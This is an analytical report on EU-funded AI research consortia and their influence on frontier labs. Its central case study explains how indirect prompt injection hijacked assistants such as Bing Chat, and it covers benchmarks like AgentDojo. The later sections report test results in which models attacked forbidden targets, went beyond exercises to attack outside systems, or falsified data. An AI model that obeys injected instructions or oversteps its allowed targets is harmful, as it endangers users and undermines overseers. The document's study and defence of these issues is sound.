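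The work plan committed ELSA to certain applications but left individual researchers fairly free to choose their problems. This weakens the objection that a consortium must keep working on whatever it proposed two years earlier, though a lump-sum grant could hold partners more tightly to their plan.

The freedom to change had a limited effect, however, since 85% of the publications were still on other subjects. This was partly because of the plan, but also because many members had specialised in computer vision, malware or optimisation for years, and some had no particular reason to stop. The Commission could have used the extra year to ask for a faster change if it had wanted one. Engel attributes the extension to language models and the AI Act, but also to the need to keep the network's existing collaborations going.

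### Other Horizon projects

The TAILOR network received €12 million for work on trustworthy AI. SAFEXPLAIN, a newer and much smaller project, worked on machine learning in vehicles.

| | ELSA | TAILOR | SAFEXPLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2022 to August 2026 | September 2020 to 2024 | October 2022 to September 2025 |
| Partners | 26 founding members | 54 | 6 |
| Subject | Robustness, privacy and human oversight | Combining learning, optimisation and reasoning in trustworthy AI | Deep learning in cars, trains and spacecraft |
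| Main outputs | Papers, benchmarks, tools and policy advice | Papers, a research roadmap and a doctoral academy shared with other networks | Safety design patterns and an open software platform |
| Most likely users | Researchers, regulators and European firms | Researchers and European industry | Manufacturers of safety-critical systems |

TAILOR had produced more than 100 scientific articles after 18 months, according to CORDIS. ELSA, with half as many partners, had produced more than 120 at the same stage. TAILOR started during the pandemic and held no project meetings in person during that time, which must have slowed it down.

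TAILOR reported that just over 14 of those articles involved two or more partners. The other 85 or so came from partners working separately. If that continued, most of the papers could have come from separate grants, without a consortium or a work plan to negotiate. TAILOR also had a fund for joint projects and visits, which it expected people to use more once they could travel, so the share of joint articles was probably lowest early on.

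ELSA's work on documents is a better example of cooperation. Researchers in Barcelona who study document reading worked with privacy specialists in Helsinki and Saarbrücken on models that answer questions about invoices without leaking their contents. They also ran a competition on the problem at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The groups might not have met without the network. A frontier lab that handles business documents could use the results, though nothing in ELSA's progress reports suggests that one has.

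SAFEXPLAIN was about safety in the engineering sense. A railway company has to show that software meets safety standards before the software can control a train, and CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* describes those standards as incompatible with the way developers build machine-learning software. The partners worked on designs that would make deep learning easier to explain, trace and certify. By July 2025 they had a demonstration of their platform for space, cars and rail, according to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). Every train maker in Europe could adopt this work without any effect on how labs train language models, so the project's success or failure is very weak evidence about frontier AI.

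AIXPERT, a newer project also listed on CORDIS, plans to build explainable systems from AI agents and multimodal foundation models and test them in fields including healthcare, recruitment and manufacturing. Its subject is closer to frontier labs' work than that of earlier projects, but it still aims to make AI easier to trust in particular industries.

### How the Commission tracked results

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, examined the Commission's support for AI research between 2014 and 2022. The Commission had no accurate overview of its AI projects because it had not labelled them consistently. To find them, the auditors searched project titles for terms such as "machine learning".

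They found that the Commission had set no targets or performance indicators for AI grants. It had not monitored what the projects contributed to European AI as a whole, and under Horizon 2020 it collected no data on results after a project ended. No single body coordinated the work, and the EU paid for three separate classifications of AI.

The auditors also examined ten finished projects in environment, transport and industrial robotics. The Commission had monitored the partners' plans for using their results while the projects were running, but did not check afterwards whether anyone had carried out the plans. In one project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars, the plan grew from about eight pages in the bid to 117 in the final version. The partners commercialised nothing, and the Commission had no evidence that anyone had continued the work.

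The auditors could measure patent applications, and found that AI projects produced fewer per €10 million than Horizon 2020 as a whole. They concluded that the EU needed more applied research. Patents are a poor measure of AI safety work, because researchers who want everyone to use a safety method have good reason not to patent it.

In another case, a German company used EU money to improve its software for running AI on complex hardware. The company was bought by an American one in 2021 and notified the EU that it would transfer its intellectual property to the new owner. The responsible EU agency did not object, and the European Court of Auditors criticised the agency's assessment as incomplete. Officials who share the EU's concern with keeping technology in Europe may record a transfer to an American lab as a loss, and they have no reason to record a lab's use of an open benchmark.

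The auditors recommended both specific targets for AI research and monitoring after projects end, to be in place by the end of 2025. The European Commission (2024) welcomed the report in its reply. It had already planned to ask Horizon Europe partners what happened to their results after their projects ended. ELSA's post-project period began only in September 2026.

These findings mean that the Commission could not have said in 2024 whether its AI safety projects had influenced a lab, because it was not collecting the information. They are about record-keeping, mostly in projects unrelated to frontier AI, and don't show that the research was bad or that nobody used it.

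### Whether the outputs were the point

ELSA's supporters can reply that papers, trained people and policy advice were what the EU paid for. The Commission had asked for a network, and ELSA's objective was to build a "virtual center of excellence" and strengthen European leadership. It did well on those terms: it published in strong venues, grew, and gave the AI Office access to people who understood the technology. Foundational research can also take many years to be applied.

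Some of the benefits should outlast the grant. ELSA's members sit on advisory boards for research programmes in Sweden and France, and its slides list ELLIOT, a follow-on project on foundation models. This suggests that the network is durable, although it could also reflect skill at winning grants.

ELSA counts competitions held, tools released and start-ups funded, but these figures would look just as good if no developer had ever read one of its papers. The public summaries of its two progress reports do not name any company that has used one of its methods in a product. More informative figures would have been easy to collect, such as how many people outside the network had submitted results to the benchmark platform. ELSA could also have reported where its doctoral students went to work, since a few graduates joining frontier labs could easily matter more than a hundred papers.

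The defence is convincing on whether ELSA fulfilled its grant, but it doesn't help much with adoption, where the best few papers matter more than the average one. If ELSA's research influenced frontier labs directly, it was most likely through some of the 15 or so publications on the safety of language models and agents. Dividing the whole €10 million by those 15 gives about €670,000 each. That calculation is harsh on a network with many other aims, but a single paper that changed how labs protect their models would be worth more than that.

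## How a consortium-funded finding reached the labs

ELSA helped fund a paper that arguably changed how labs protect their models. In February 2023, six researchers in Saarbrücken showed that attackers can take over an AI system's behaviour through text it retrieves during a task. They called the attack indirect prompt injection, and several large AI companies have since built defences against it.

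### The discovery

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's words as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. This basic weakness was already public in September 2022. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites two posts from that month. Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could make OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore its earlier instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote about such "prompt injection" on his blog. Both were independent researchers, and ELSA had started less than two weeks earlier.

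This direct attack mostly affects the attacker's own chatbot session. Kai Greshake, who worked at the Saarbrücken security firm sequire technology and was at Saarland University, realised that the same trick would work through web pages and other text that an assistant reads for its user.

One evening in February 2023, Greshake phoned the firm's founder, Christoph Endres, about something "too big for my blog", Endres recalled in *How the Startup Sequire Technology Is Shaping Security Standards for Language Models* (Baus, 2025). That night Endres called a professor at CISPA, the research centre that coordinates ELSA, to ask for experts who could check the idea. The group posted a paper online a week later.

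The two sides describe their roles a little differently. Endres says CISPA validated a discovery that Greshake had already made. Sahar Abdelnabi, then a doctoral student at CISPA, said the firm had brought a hypothesis, which their first joint experiments confirmed (Koltermann, 2023, *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers*). In both accounts the idea came from outside ELSA, since CISPA is the only Saarbrücken organisation that CORDIS lists in the consortium.

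### What the group could and could not test

The group first attacked assistants it had built itself. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) connected OpenAI models, including GPT-4, to mock tools for searching the web, handling email and storing notes. The tools returned only prepared content, so the attacks could not reach a real website or inbox. An injected instruction could make an assistant email the attack to the user's contacts or fetch new instructions from the attacker's server. It could also make the assistant save the attack in its notes and follow it again in a later session.

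The researchers then tested real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, and its sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions where a human reader would not see them, in web pages stored on their own computers. Bing Chat then tried to coax users into revealing their names, offered them fraudulent links and gave false summaries of search results. It also obeyed kinds of instructions that its filters blocked when a user typed them. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, was harder to attack, and the injections worked much less well inside larger programs.

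The researchers demonstrated the attacks but did not measure the attacks' success rate. They reported that the attacks were easy to write and that the first draft often worked.

Lack of access limited the study. The researchers could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, which connect a model to people's files or to other services. They also could not use the version of GPT-4 that reads images, so they tested instructions hidden in pictures on smaller models. Companies kept their defences secret, so the researchers could not add them to their own test systems.

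None of this prevented the discovery, because the weakness comes from how language models process text, and outsiders can find it by sending text to a model.

Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft what they had found and published their code and prompts. They considered it a "grey area" whether they had found a completely new vulnerability, because people already knew that prompts could steer a model. In August 2023 the companies still had no complete fix, according to Koltermann.

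### Warnings from Germany's cybersecurity agency

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published a position paper on large language models on 15 May 2023, according to the document history in a later edition, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024). Koltermann, writing for CISPA, credits the Saarbrücken group with prompting the position paper. This is probably too generous, because the BSI was writing about the opportunities and risks of language models in general, and ChatGPT's success had given it plenty of reason to write about them.

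The connection is much clearer for BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a July 2023 warning devoted to this attack. The agency called the weakness intrinsic to language models built into applications. It advised companies to assess the risk before connecting a model to other software and to have a person approve any potentially critical action.

In slides for a talk, Endres claims that the July warning was based on the group's research. He makes the same claim about OWASP's list of threats to language models. OWASP, an American non-profit that publishes software security standards, ranks prompt injection first. Greshake co-wrote the list, which supports the claim, but the top entry also covers direct injection, which Goodside and Willison had publicised earlier.

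In November 2025 the BSI published a guide to countermeasures for developers and IT managers (Paganini, 2025, *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*). Nearly three years after the discovery, the agency warned that even the top AI providers were struggling to stop instructions hidden in websites, emails and files (The Decoder, *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*).

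A government warning may put pressure on labs through their customers, even though it doesn't count as adoption by a lab. A company that follows the BSI's advice has reason to ask how a product handles injected text.

### What the companies did

The most detailed account of the companies' response is *Research Statement* by Abdelnabi, a co-author of the paper, who has an interest in its influence. She writes that after the disclosure, the flaw became the main AI vulnerability treated as critical or important by Microsoft's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. She adds that OpenAI now trains its models to resist prompt injection, and points to classifiers that scan incoming text for attacks, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard.

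In 2024 OpenAI published a training method called the "instruction hierarchy", which teaches a model to give its developer's instructions priority over the user's and to disregard orders in retrieved text. Microsoft researchers proposed marking retrieved text with special delimiters, so that the model can recognise it as data.

By 2026 labs were also reporting indirect prompt injection tests in their system cards. The table shows which of the four levels of adoption each of these steps represents.

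| Step | Level | Connection to the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| BSI warnings, 2023 and 2025 | None, because the BSI is not a lab | Close for the July 2023 warning |
| Nearly 500 citations by August 2025 | 1, citing | Direct |
| Injection tests in system cards, 2026 | 2, testing | Same problem, but not necessarily the same test material |
| OpenAI's training, and Microsoft's and Meta's classifiers | 3, building in | Same problem, with methods developed elsewhere |
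| Microsoft's severity ratings | Close to 4, deciding | Close, according to Abdelnabi |

Endres's citation count does not separate labs from universities, but there are so many citations that some almost certainly came from labs. The system cards are weaker evidence of influence. Greshake and colleagues wrote their prompts for the spring 2023 version of Bing Chat, and they would reveal little about a 2026 model. A lab that writes new attacks has taken up the problem without using the group's material.

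The defences are also only loosely connected to the paper. The paper offered no reliable remedy, so the labs had to develop their own methods or use other people's. This counts as influence, but less than level three normally means, because the labs did not build the researchers' own method into their products.

Microsoft's severity ratings come closest to level four because they affect how urgently the company deals with a flaw. But Abdelnabi does not describe Microsoft delaying or withholding a product because of the attack. Microsoft is also a borderline frontier lab, since the version of Bing Chat the group attacked ran on OpenAI's model.

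Abdelnabi may have influenced Microsoft as much as the paper did. After her doctorate she joined Microsoft and worked on AI vulnerabilities at its Security Response Center, where her team helped set the severity guidelines. She also worked on a new detector that compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads a piece of retrieved text. A characteristic change suggests that the model has picked up new instructions. The detector performed almost perfectly in her group's tests, and she was trying to get it tested and possibly deployed at Microsoft. Deployment there would be a clear case of level three.

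She has since returned to publicly funded research and leads a group in Tübingen, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Sahar Abdelnabi*. Her career supports the argument that the people a consortium trains can matter more than its papers, although she started her doctorate in 2019, three years before ELSA began.

### AgentDojo, a benchmark with other funders

A lab needs a repeatable test to measure its progress against prompt injection, and the 2023 paper did not provide one. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the firm Invariant Labs released such a test, AgentDojo, in June 2024. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, and gives an AI agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising the day's appointments.

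The researchers also wrote 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the wrong account. They paired every task with every goal in the same setting, which produced 629 security test cases:

*(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629*

Each pair gives the number of user tasks, then the number of attacker goals, for workspace, Slack, travel and banking in that order. The benchmark's code checks what the agent did, for instance whether it transferred the money. Some earlier benchmarks used another language model as the judge, but an injected instruction could fool the judge as well as the agent.

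In the first tests, the best agents solved less than 66% of the tasks when not under attack. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. One simple defence, which made the agent choose its tools before it read anything untrusted, cut the attackers' success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. But it cannot help when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases.

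Governments and labs have both used AgentDojo. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute used it to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Later that year Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used it in a study that broke 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr were still using it in June 2026, on models including GPT-5, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. AgentDojo reaches level two because lab researchers used it in the Nasr study, though they were testing defences and not deciding whether to release a model.

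ETH Zurich is a founding member of ELSA, but the AgentDojo paper's acknowledgements do not mention the network. Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, supported Edoardo Debenedetti, and a Swiss National Science Foundation project grant supported Jie Zhang. The EU probably would not have paid for ETH's work anyway, because CORDIS lists ELSA's Zurich members as partners, who normally receive no EU money, and Switzerland funded the Swiss part of the network.

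ELSA members published AgentDojo, but ELSA should not be credited with it. The 2023 paper did contribute to the benchmark, since Debenedetti and colleagues cite it for the attack they test. They also cite four of Willison's blog posts.

The network did bring the two groups together on another project. A paper on the 2024 chatbot security contest, listed in Angelov's slides, has authors from both the indirect prompt injection paper and AgentDojo.

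### What the grant added

Greshake and colleagues acknowledge that ELSA partly funded their work but do not give an amount. It cannot have been large, because three of the six authors were at CISPA, and two of those were professors with other duties. If all three had worked full-time from mid-February to early May 2023, when the group released an expanded version, their time would have cost less than €45,000 at the Commission's rate for research staff, and ELSA paid only part of the cost. A nine-partner consortium typically spends more than €45,000 on writing one bid.

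ELSA's objective does not mention language models, so nobody had promised the Commission work on prompt injection, but the paper fitted under the cybersecurity use case. ELSA based much of the language model chapter in its August 2023 research agenda on the paper.

The paper would almost certainly have appeared without ELSA. Greshake already had the idea, and sequire went to CISPA for its expertise. Before the current chatbots appeared, Abdelnabi had studied a similar attack, in which someone plants false evidence online to mislead a fact-checking model. CISPA, a permanent research centre with its own public funding, could surely have spared three people for a week. Without the grant, the expanded version might have come out later or covered fewer attacks.

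Others would probably have found the problem soon anyway. Greshake and colleagues noted that by May 2023 users were already leaving instructions for Bing Chat on their own web pages. According to ELSA, OpenAI had also acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that trusted text is hard to separate from untrusted text. Bing Chat was reading web pages for many users, so without the paper the discovery seems unlikely to have been delayed by more than a few months. The paper gave the labs an earlier warning and a systematic account of the possible harms, which was useful while they were adding search and email to their products.

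The researchers went from a phone call to a paper in a week because they didn't need to ask a funder first. If they had applied for a new Horizon grant that February, they would have waited about eight months after the deadline for the money. ELSA's supporters could fairly say that research grants are supposed to give good people this freedom to follow up an unexpected idea. That is an argument for flexible funding, which CISPA's own budget or a single-team grant could have provided just as well. The collaboration was between neighbours in one city, and none of ELSA's other members took part.

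The consortium's own contribution is easier to see in what followed. ELSA took the subject to EU officials in 2023, and its coordinator, Fritz (2025), raised indirect prompt injection at an AI Office workshop. A single research group would have found it harder to get officials to listen.

Two public summaries of ELSA's reporting to the Commission, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* and *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, do not mention prompt injection, although the first covers the months in which the group made the discovery and the BSI issued its warning. An official who relied on these summaries would not have known that the grant had helped pay for the finding.

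## Who paid for the safety methods that labs report using

The prompt injection paper is only one case, and it may be unusual. A broader check is to take the tests and safeguards that frontier labs describe in their system cards and find out who paid for them.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI names many of the outside organisations whose tests it used and explains which results affected its safeguards, but it does not say who funded the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published two days earlier, covers outside testing by METR, a non-profit that measures how much models can do on their own, and two of the cybersecurity benchmarks that OpenAI used. Anthropic upgraded both models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and METR again contributed a report, according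 to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Google DeepMind is harder to include. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 cards for Gemini models, dated between February and November 2026, but the company has been less open about outsiders' role in its testing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, Google used its own datasets to test for cyberattacks and deception, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT. It used RE-Bench, a METR benchmark, to test for autonomy, and did not name the outsiders who attacked the Gemini app to find its weaknesses. Nobody can trace the funding of an unnamed tester, and RE-Bench is an old result, so the sample below covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

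### Fifteen outside tests

The table lists tests of dangerous abilities, misbehaviour or resistance to attack. Someone outside the lab using each test built it, helped write it or supplied its data. The table leaves out general exams, such as the science questions in GPQA, and several tests that closely resemble others in it. The sample is small and not random, and it depends heavily on OpenAI, whose card includes every test but METR's.

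The funding column shows the main source of income for the organisation behind each test, which is less precise than a list of grants. A non-profit funded mainly by donations may still have charged a lab for a particular test. The source is usually unclear for university groups, because they may hold several kinds of grant at once.

Level four means that OpenAI compares the score with a threshold for a danger rating, and the rating determines which safeguards the model needs. "Close to 4" means that the result informed a rating but OpenAI gave no cut-off.

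| Test | Maker | Main source of money | Used by | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | SecureBio, with the Center for AI Safety | Philanthropy | OpenAI, Anthropic | 4 |
| ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | FutureHouse | Philanthropy | OpenAI | 4 |
| Quiz on hands-on biology | Gryphon Scientific, with OpenAI | Company | OpenAI | 4 |
| Predicting how changes affect a virus used in gene therapy | Dyno Therapeutics | Company | OpenAI | 4 |
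| Predicting the results of a coronavirus experiment | Unnamed academic group, with OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | 4 |
| ExploitBench, on attacking a browser component | Not named by OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI, Anthropic | Close to 4 |
| ExploitGym, on turning software flaws into attacks | Academic researchers | Unclear | OpenAI, Anthropic | Close to 4 |
| FrontierCyber and two other sets of hacking challenges | Irregular | Company | OpenAI | Close to 4 |
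| IPI Arena, on indirect prompt injection | Gray Swan | Company | OpenAI | 2 |
| Simulated attacks on open-source software | UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | OpenAI | 2 |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | Apollo Research | Philanthropy at first | OpenAI | 2 |
| Outside testing of Claude | METR | Philanthropy | Anthropic | 2 |
| WMDP, on knowledge useful for weapons | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academics | Mainly philanthropy | OpenAI | 2 |
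| CoT-Control, on whether a model can disguise its reasoning | University and OpenAI researchers | Unclear | OpenAI | 2 |
| SHADE-Arena, on hidden sabotage | Anthropic, Scale AI and others | Company | OpenAI | 2 |

Philanthropy supported five of the 15 tests, companies supported another five, and one came from a government institute. The funding of the other four is unclear. None of the 11 tests with a known source was funded by a consortium grant.

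The philanthropic money comes from a few funders. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has supported SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. FutureHouse started with money from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The companies are more varied. Irregular and Gray Swan sell security testing, while Dyno develops gene therapies and has data that OpenAI wanted.

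None of the 11 outside tests came from a consortium, but a sample this small is weak evidence that consortia produce few such tests. If consortia produced a share *p* of all outside tests, a random sample of 11 would include none of theirs with probability *(1 − p)^11*, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 24%. Even a random sample of this size therefore could not rule out that a fifth of the tests came from consortia.

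### How an outside score affects a decision

Biology offers the clearest example of how an outside test can affect a lab's decisions. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model it rates "High", meaning the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It bases the rating on four main tests, along with expert red-teaming, outside evaluations and earlier laboratory studies.

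| Test | Questions | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon's quiz | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's own | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to answer. Three of the four scores were above the threshold, so OpenAI treated Astra as High.

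VCT is likely to become more important. OpenAI thinks that Gryphon's quiz and TroubleshootingBench may have become too easy to be informative, and is considering dropping both. Of the two tests that would remain, only VCT would support the High rating, because Astra scored below the threshold on ProtocolQA. Unless OpenAI added new tests, the rating would then depend in large part on a test from a donor-funded non-profit.

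It is less clear that VCT changed the outcome in September. Astra would still have passed two of the four thresholds with a low VCT score, and OpenAI describes the rating as a precaution. VCT meets the definition of level four because OpenAI built it into the decision, but it was not the only reason.

Competing labs have also used VCT, and it has stayed in use for more than a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed it among the biology tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, along with part of LAB-Bench, the collection that contains ProtocolQA. It listed none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

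Consortia could be well suited to making a test like this. Virologists wrote VCT's questions and reviewed each other's, and SecureBio recruited 36 experts as a human comparison, who averaged 22.1%. The work required specialists from many laboratories but no access to an AI lab's training systems, and partners in several countries could have shared it. SecureBio did it without a Horizon grant, and WMDP also brought together a large group of academics and consultants without one. Cooperation on this scale is clearly valuable to labs, but a consortium grant isn't the only way to pay for it.

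### The growing use of unpublished data

OpenAI has a higher biology rating, "Critical", for models that could help an expert create a new kind of threat or carry out the whole process alone. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three older tests for this rating with three new ones, all based on unpublished experiments. One uses data from Velocity Bio, a small drug-discovery company, on 411 variants of a human protein. Another uses an academic group's results on three bat coronaviruses. Astra stayed below the provisional threshold on all three new tests and on Dyno's, the older test that OpenAI kept.

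The data had to be unpublished because a model may have seen any public data during training. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old software flaws inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from 2024 from memory.

Horizon's open-data rules make a consortium's test easy for every lab to use, but also likely to end up in training data. The rules allow exceptions, so partners could keep part of a test private and run it for any lab that asked. They would have to plan for that in the bid, because someone would have to maintain the private questions after the grant ends.

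A good test also becomes obsolete quickly. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench, an academic cybersecurity benchmark from 2025, because models now do too well on it. It lasted about as long as a Horizon consortium will probably take to get from its bid to its first published result.

The coronavirus test also shows how public funding can go unnoticed. OpenAI does not name the academic group or its funders. The group had already done the experiments, and ordinary biology grants probably paid for them. A search for AI safety funding would miss those grants, even though the results now help OpenAI decide how dangerous its models are.

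Gryphon Scientific's quiz may have a similar history. The table counts Gryphon as a company, but the expertise OpenAI bought from it came partly from government contracts, including a large study for the US National Institutes of Health on the risks of making viruses more dangerous.

### Tests of hacking and misbehaviour

In cybersecurity, OpenAI relied on both public benchmarks and its own staff. ExploitGym contains 869 software flaws, and a model succeeds only if it turns one into a working attack. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

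OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, and strengthened its safeguards. The outside results supported this rating, but the company also had strong evidence of its own. Its experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack on the official release, which took 41 hours in total. OpenAI would probably have chosen the same rating without ExploitGym or Irregular.

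OpenAI found a second use for ExploitGym, which its creators may not have expected, as a test of whether models attack forbidden targets. A real security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had shown OpenAI that difficult ExploitGym problems could lead its models to misbehave. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby, to see whether a model stuck on the original problem would attack it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. This kind of reuse is one of the better arguments for open benchmarks, since OpenAI could adapt ExploitGym without its creators' help.

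Labs can also influence the benchmarks they use. OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited. OpenAI wrote a better grader and suggested that the maintainer adopt it.

The tests for misbehaviour had less visible influence on OpenAI's decisions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs, but in only two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI reported the institute's findings alongside its own more favourable ones but did not make the release depend on them, so the institute's findings count as level two.

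The British institute has one row in the table, although it did several pieces of work for the same card. The institute also found that Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each piece of work had its own row, government institutes would have a larger share.

Apollo Research tested whether Astra would deceive people or sabotage their work. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo advised against reading much into such low rates, because Astra often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days.

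OpenAI tested for indirect prompt injection, the subject of the Saarbrücken paper, with its own automated attacker and Gray Swan's IPI Arena, and did not report a score on AgentDojo. Gray Swan chose 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026 and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's founders came from Carnegie Mellon University, where American government agencies had helped pay for their earlier research on attacking language models. A system card that names a company can therefore leave out public funding from only a few years earlier.

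### Outside methods in training

All 15 items are tests. None reaches level three (building in), probably mainly because labs write system cards to report test results rather than to explain where their training methods came from.

OpenAI's card has only 13 references, and they give an idea of how strong this effect is. Six are OpenAI publications, two are papers its staff wrote with outsiders, and five describe outside benchmarks. The only one about a training method is on GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. The card's short account of how reinforcement learning teaches models to reason has no references.

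Finding older funding requires tracing particular methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is usually described as a lab invention, while the idea behind OpenAI's activation classifiers came from a university.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF helped turn language models into useful assistants. People first compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

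The reward model gives every answer a score *r*. Developers usually adjust the scores so that this formula fits the choices people made:

*probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))*

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, it is about 73%.

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements on short video clips. People could recognise a good backflip, even though nobody could have written a simple formula for one. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Companies paid for this work, but RLHF's history began before 2017, so it is not a clear example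 of a safety method that companies paid for themselves.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) acknowledges that it follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues in France. In a 2012 paper, Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag proposed having an expert rank a machine's attempts at a task and having the machine learn from the rankings. One of their examples was swarm robotics, where an expert would struggle to define good behaviour in advance or to demonstrate it.

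According to the paper's acknowledgements, Akrour's funding came from Symbrion, an EU consortium project under the FP7 programme that worked on swarms of small robots that could join together. European consortium money therefore contributed to one of the most important training methods that frontier labs have used. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the method five years after the paper, and it reached the public in ChatGPT after ten.

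The Symbrion grant deserves only a little of the credit for RLHF, and something like RLHF would almost certainly exist without it. Researchers in Germany and the United States were working on similar ideas at about the same time, and a group in Texas had trained software from human approval in 2009. The French national research agency also supported the 2012 paper. In 2017, the labs took the large step of making the approach work with deep neural networks and a practical amount of human effort.

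Symbrion was a robotics project, and an official reviewing it in 2013 could not have known that a paper on ranking robots' behaviour would matter for chatbots. A single-team grant could have paid for the same work, as with the prompt injection paper.

### Activation classifiers

OpenAI also protects GPT-6 Astra with activation classifiers, which look for signs of harmful content inside the model instead of in its words. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations, and a classifier learns which patterns in them tend to come before a harmful answer. When it detects one of these patterns, OpenAI's system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system blocks the answer if the check confirms the danger and otherwise resumes sending the text.

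The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training finds values of *w* and *b* that separate harmful examples from harmless ones. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations.

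Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal popularised linear probes in a 2016 paper that used them to study what information each layer of an image classifier contained. Around the same time, other university researchers were using similar probes to study language. Chatbots could not yet give dangerous answers, so blocking those answers was not yet a goal.

Canadian public money was important here. Bengio held a federally funded Canada Research Chair, and the country's science funding council had supported the Montreal group for many years. Companies also gave the group money. All of this was long-term support for a strong research group and its leader, not a consortium grant in the European sense.

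The link between the 2016 paper and OpenAI's safeguard is less certain than the one between Akrour and RLHF, because OpenAI cites no source for its classifiers and does not say whether they are linear. The basic idea is also simple enough that several groups could have had it independently. But the method had been a standard research tool for years before OpenAI first deployed activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 Sol, and universities did much of the work that made it standard. This would be level three in the table, because the work had public funding but the card never mentions it.

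### What funding records miss

Acknowledgements would be a better source than an organisation's general finances because they list the grants that supported a particular project. But they usually leave out professors' salaries, university computers and the education of the people involved. Jan Leike, for example, had completed a doctorate at the Australian National University shortly before the 2017 RLHF paper. No list of the paper's grants would include that training, though it probably mattered more to his work than many grants do.

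Acknowledgements can also make a funder's contribution look larger than it was. A funder that paid for one conference trip may get the same credit as one that paid a salary for three years. Akrour's acknowledgement is unusually helpful because it identifies whom the project funded.

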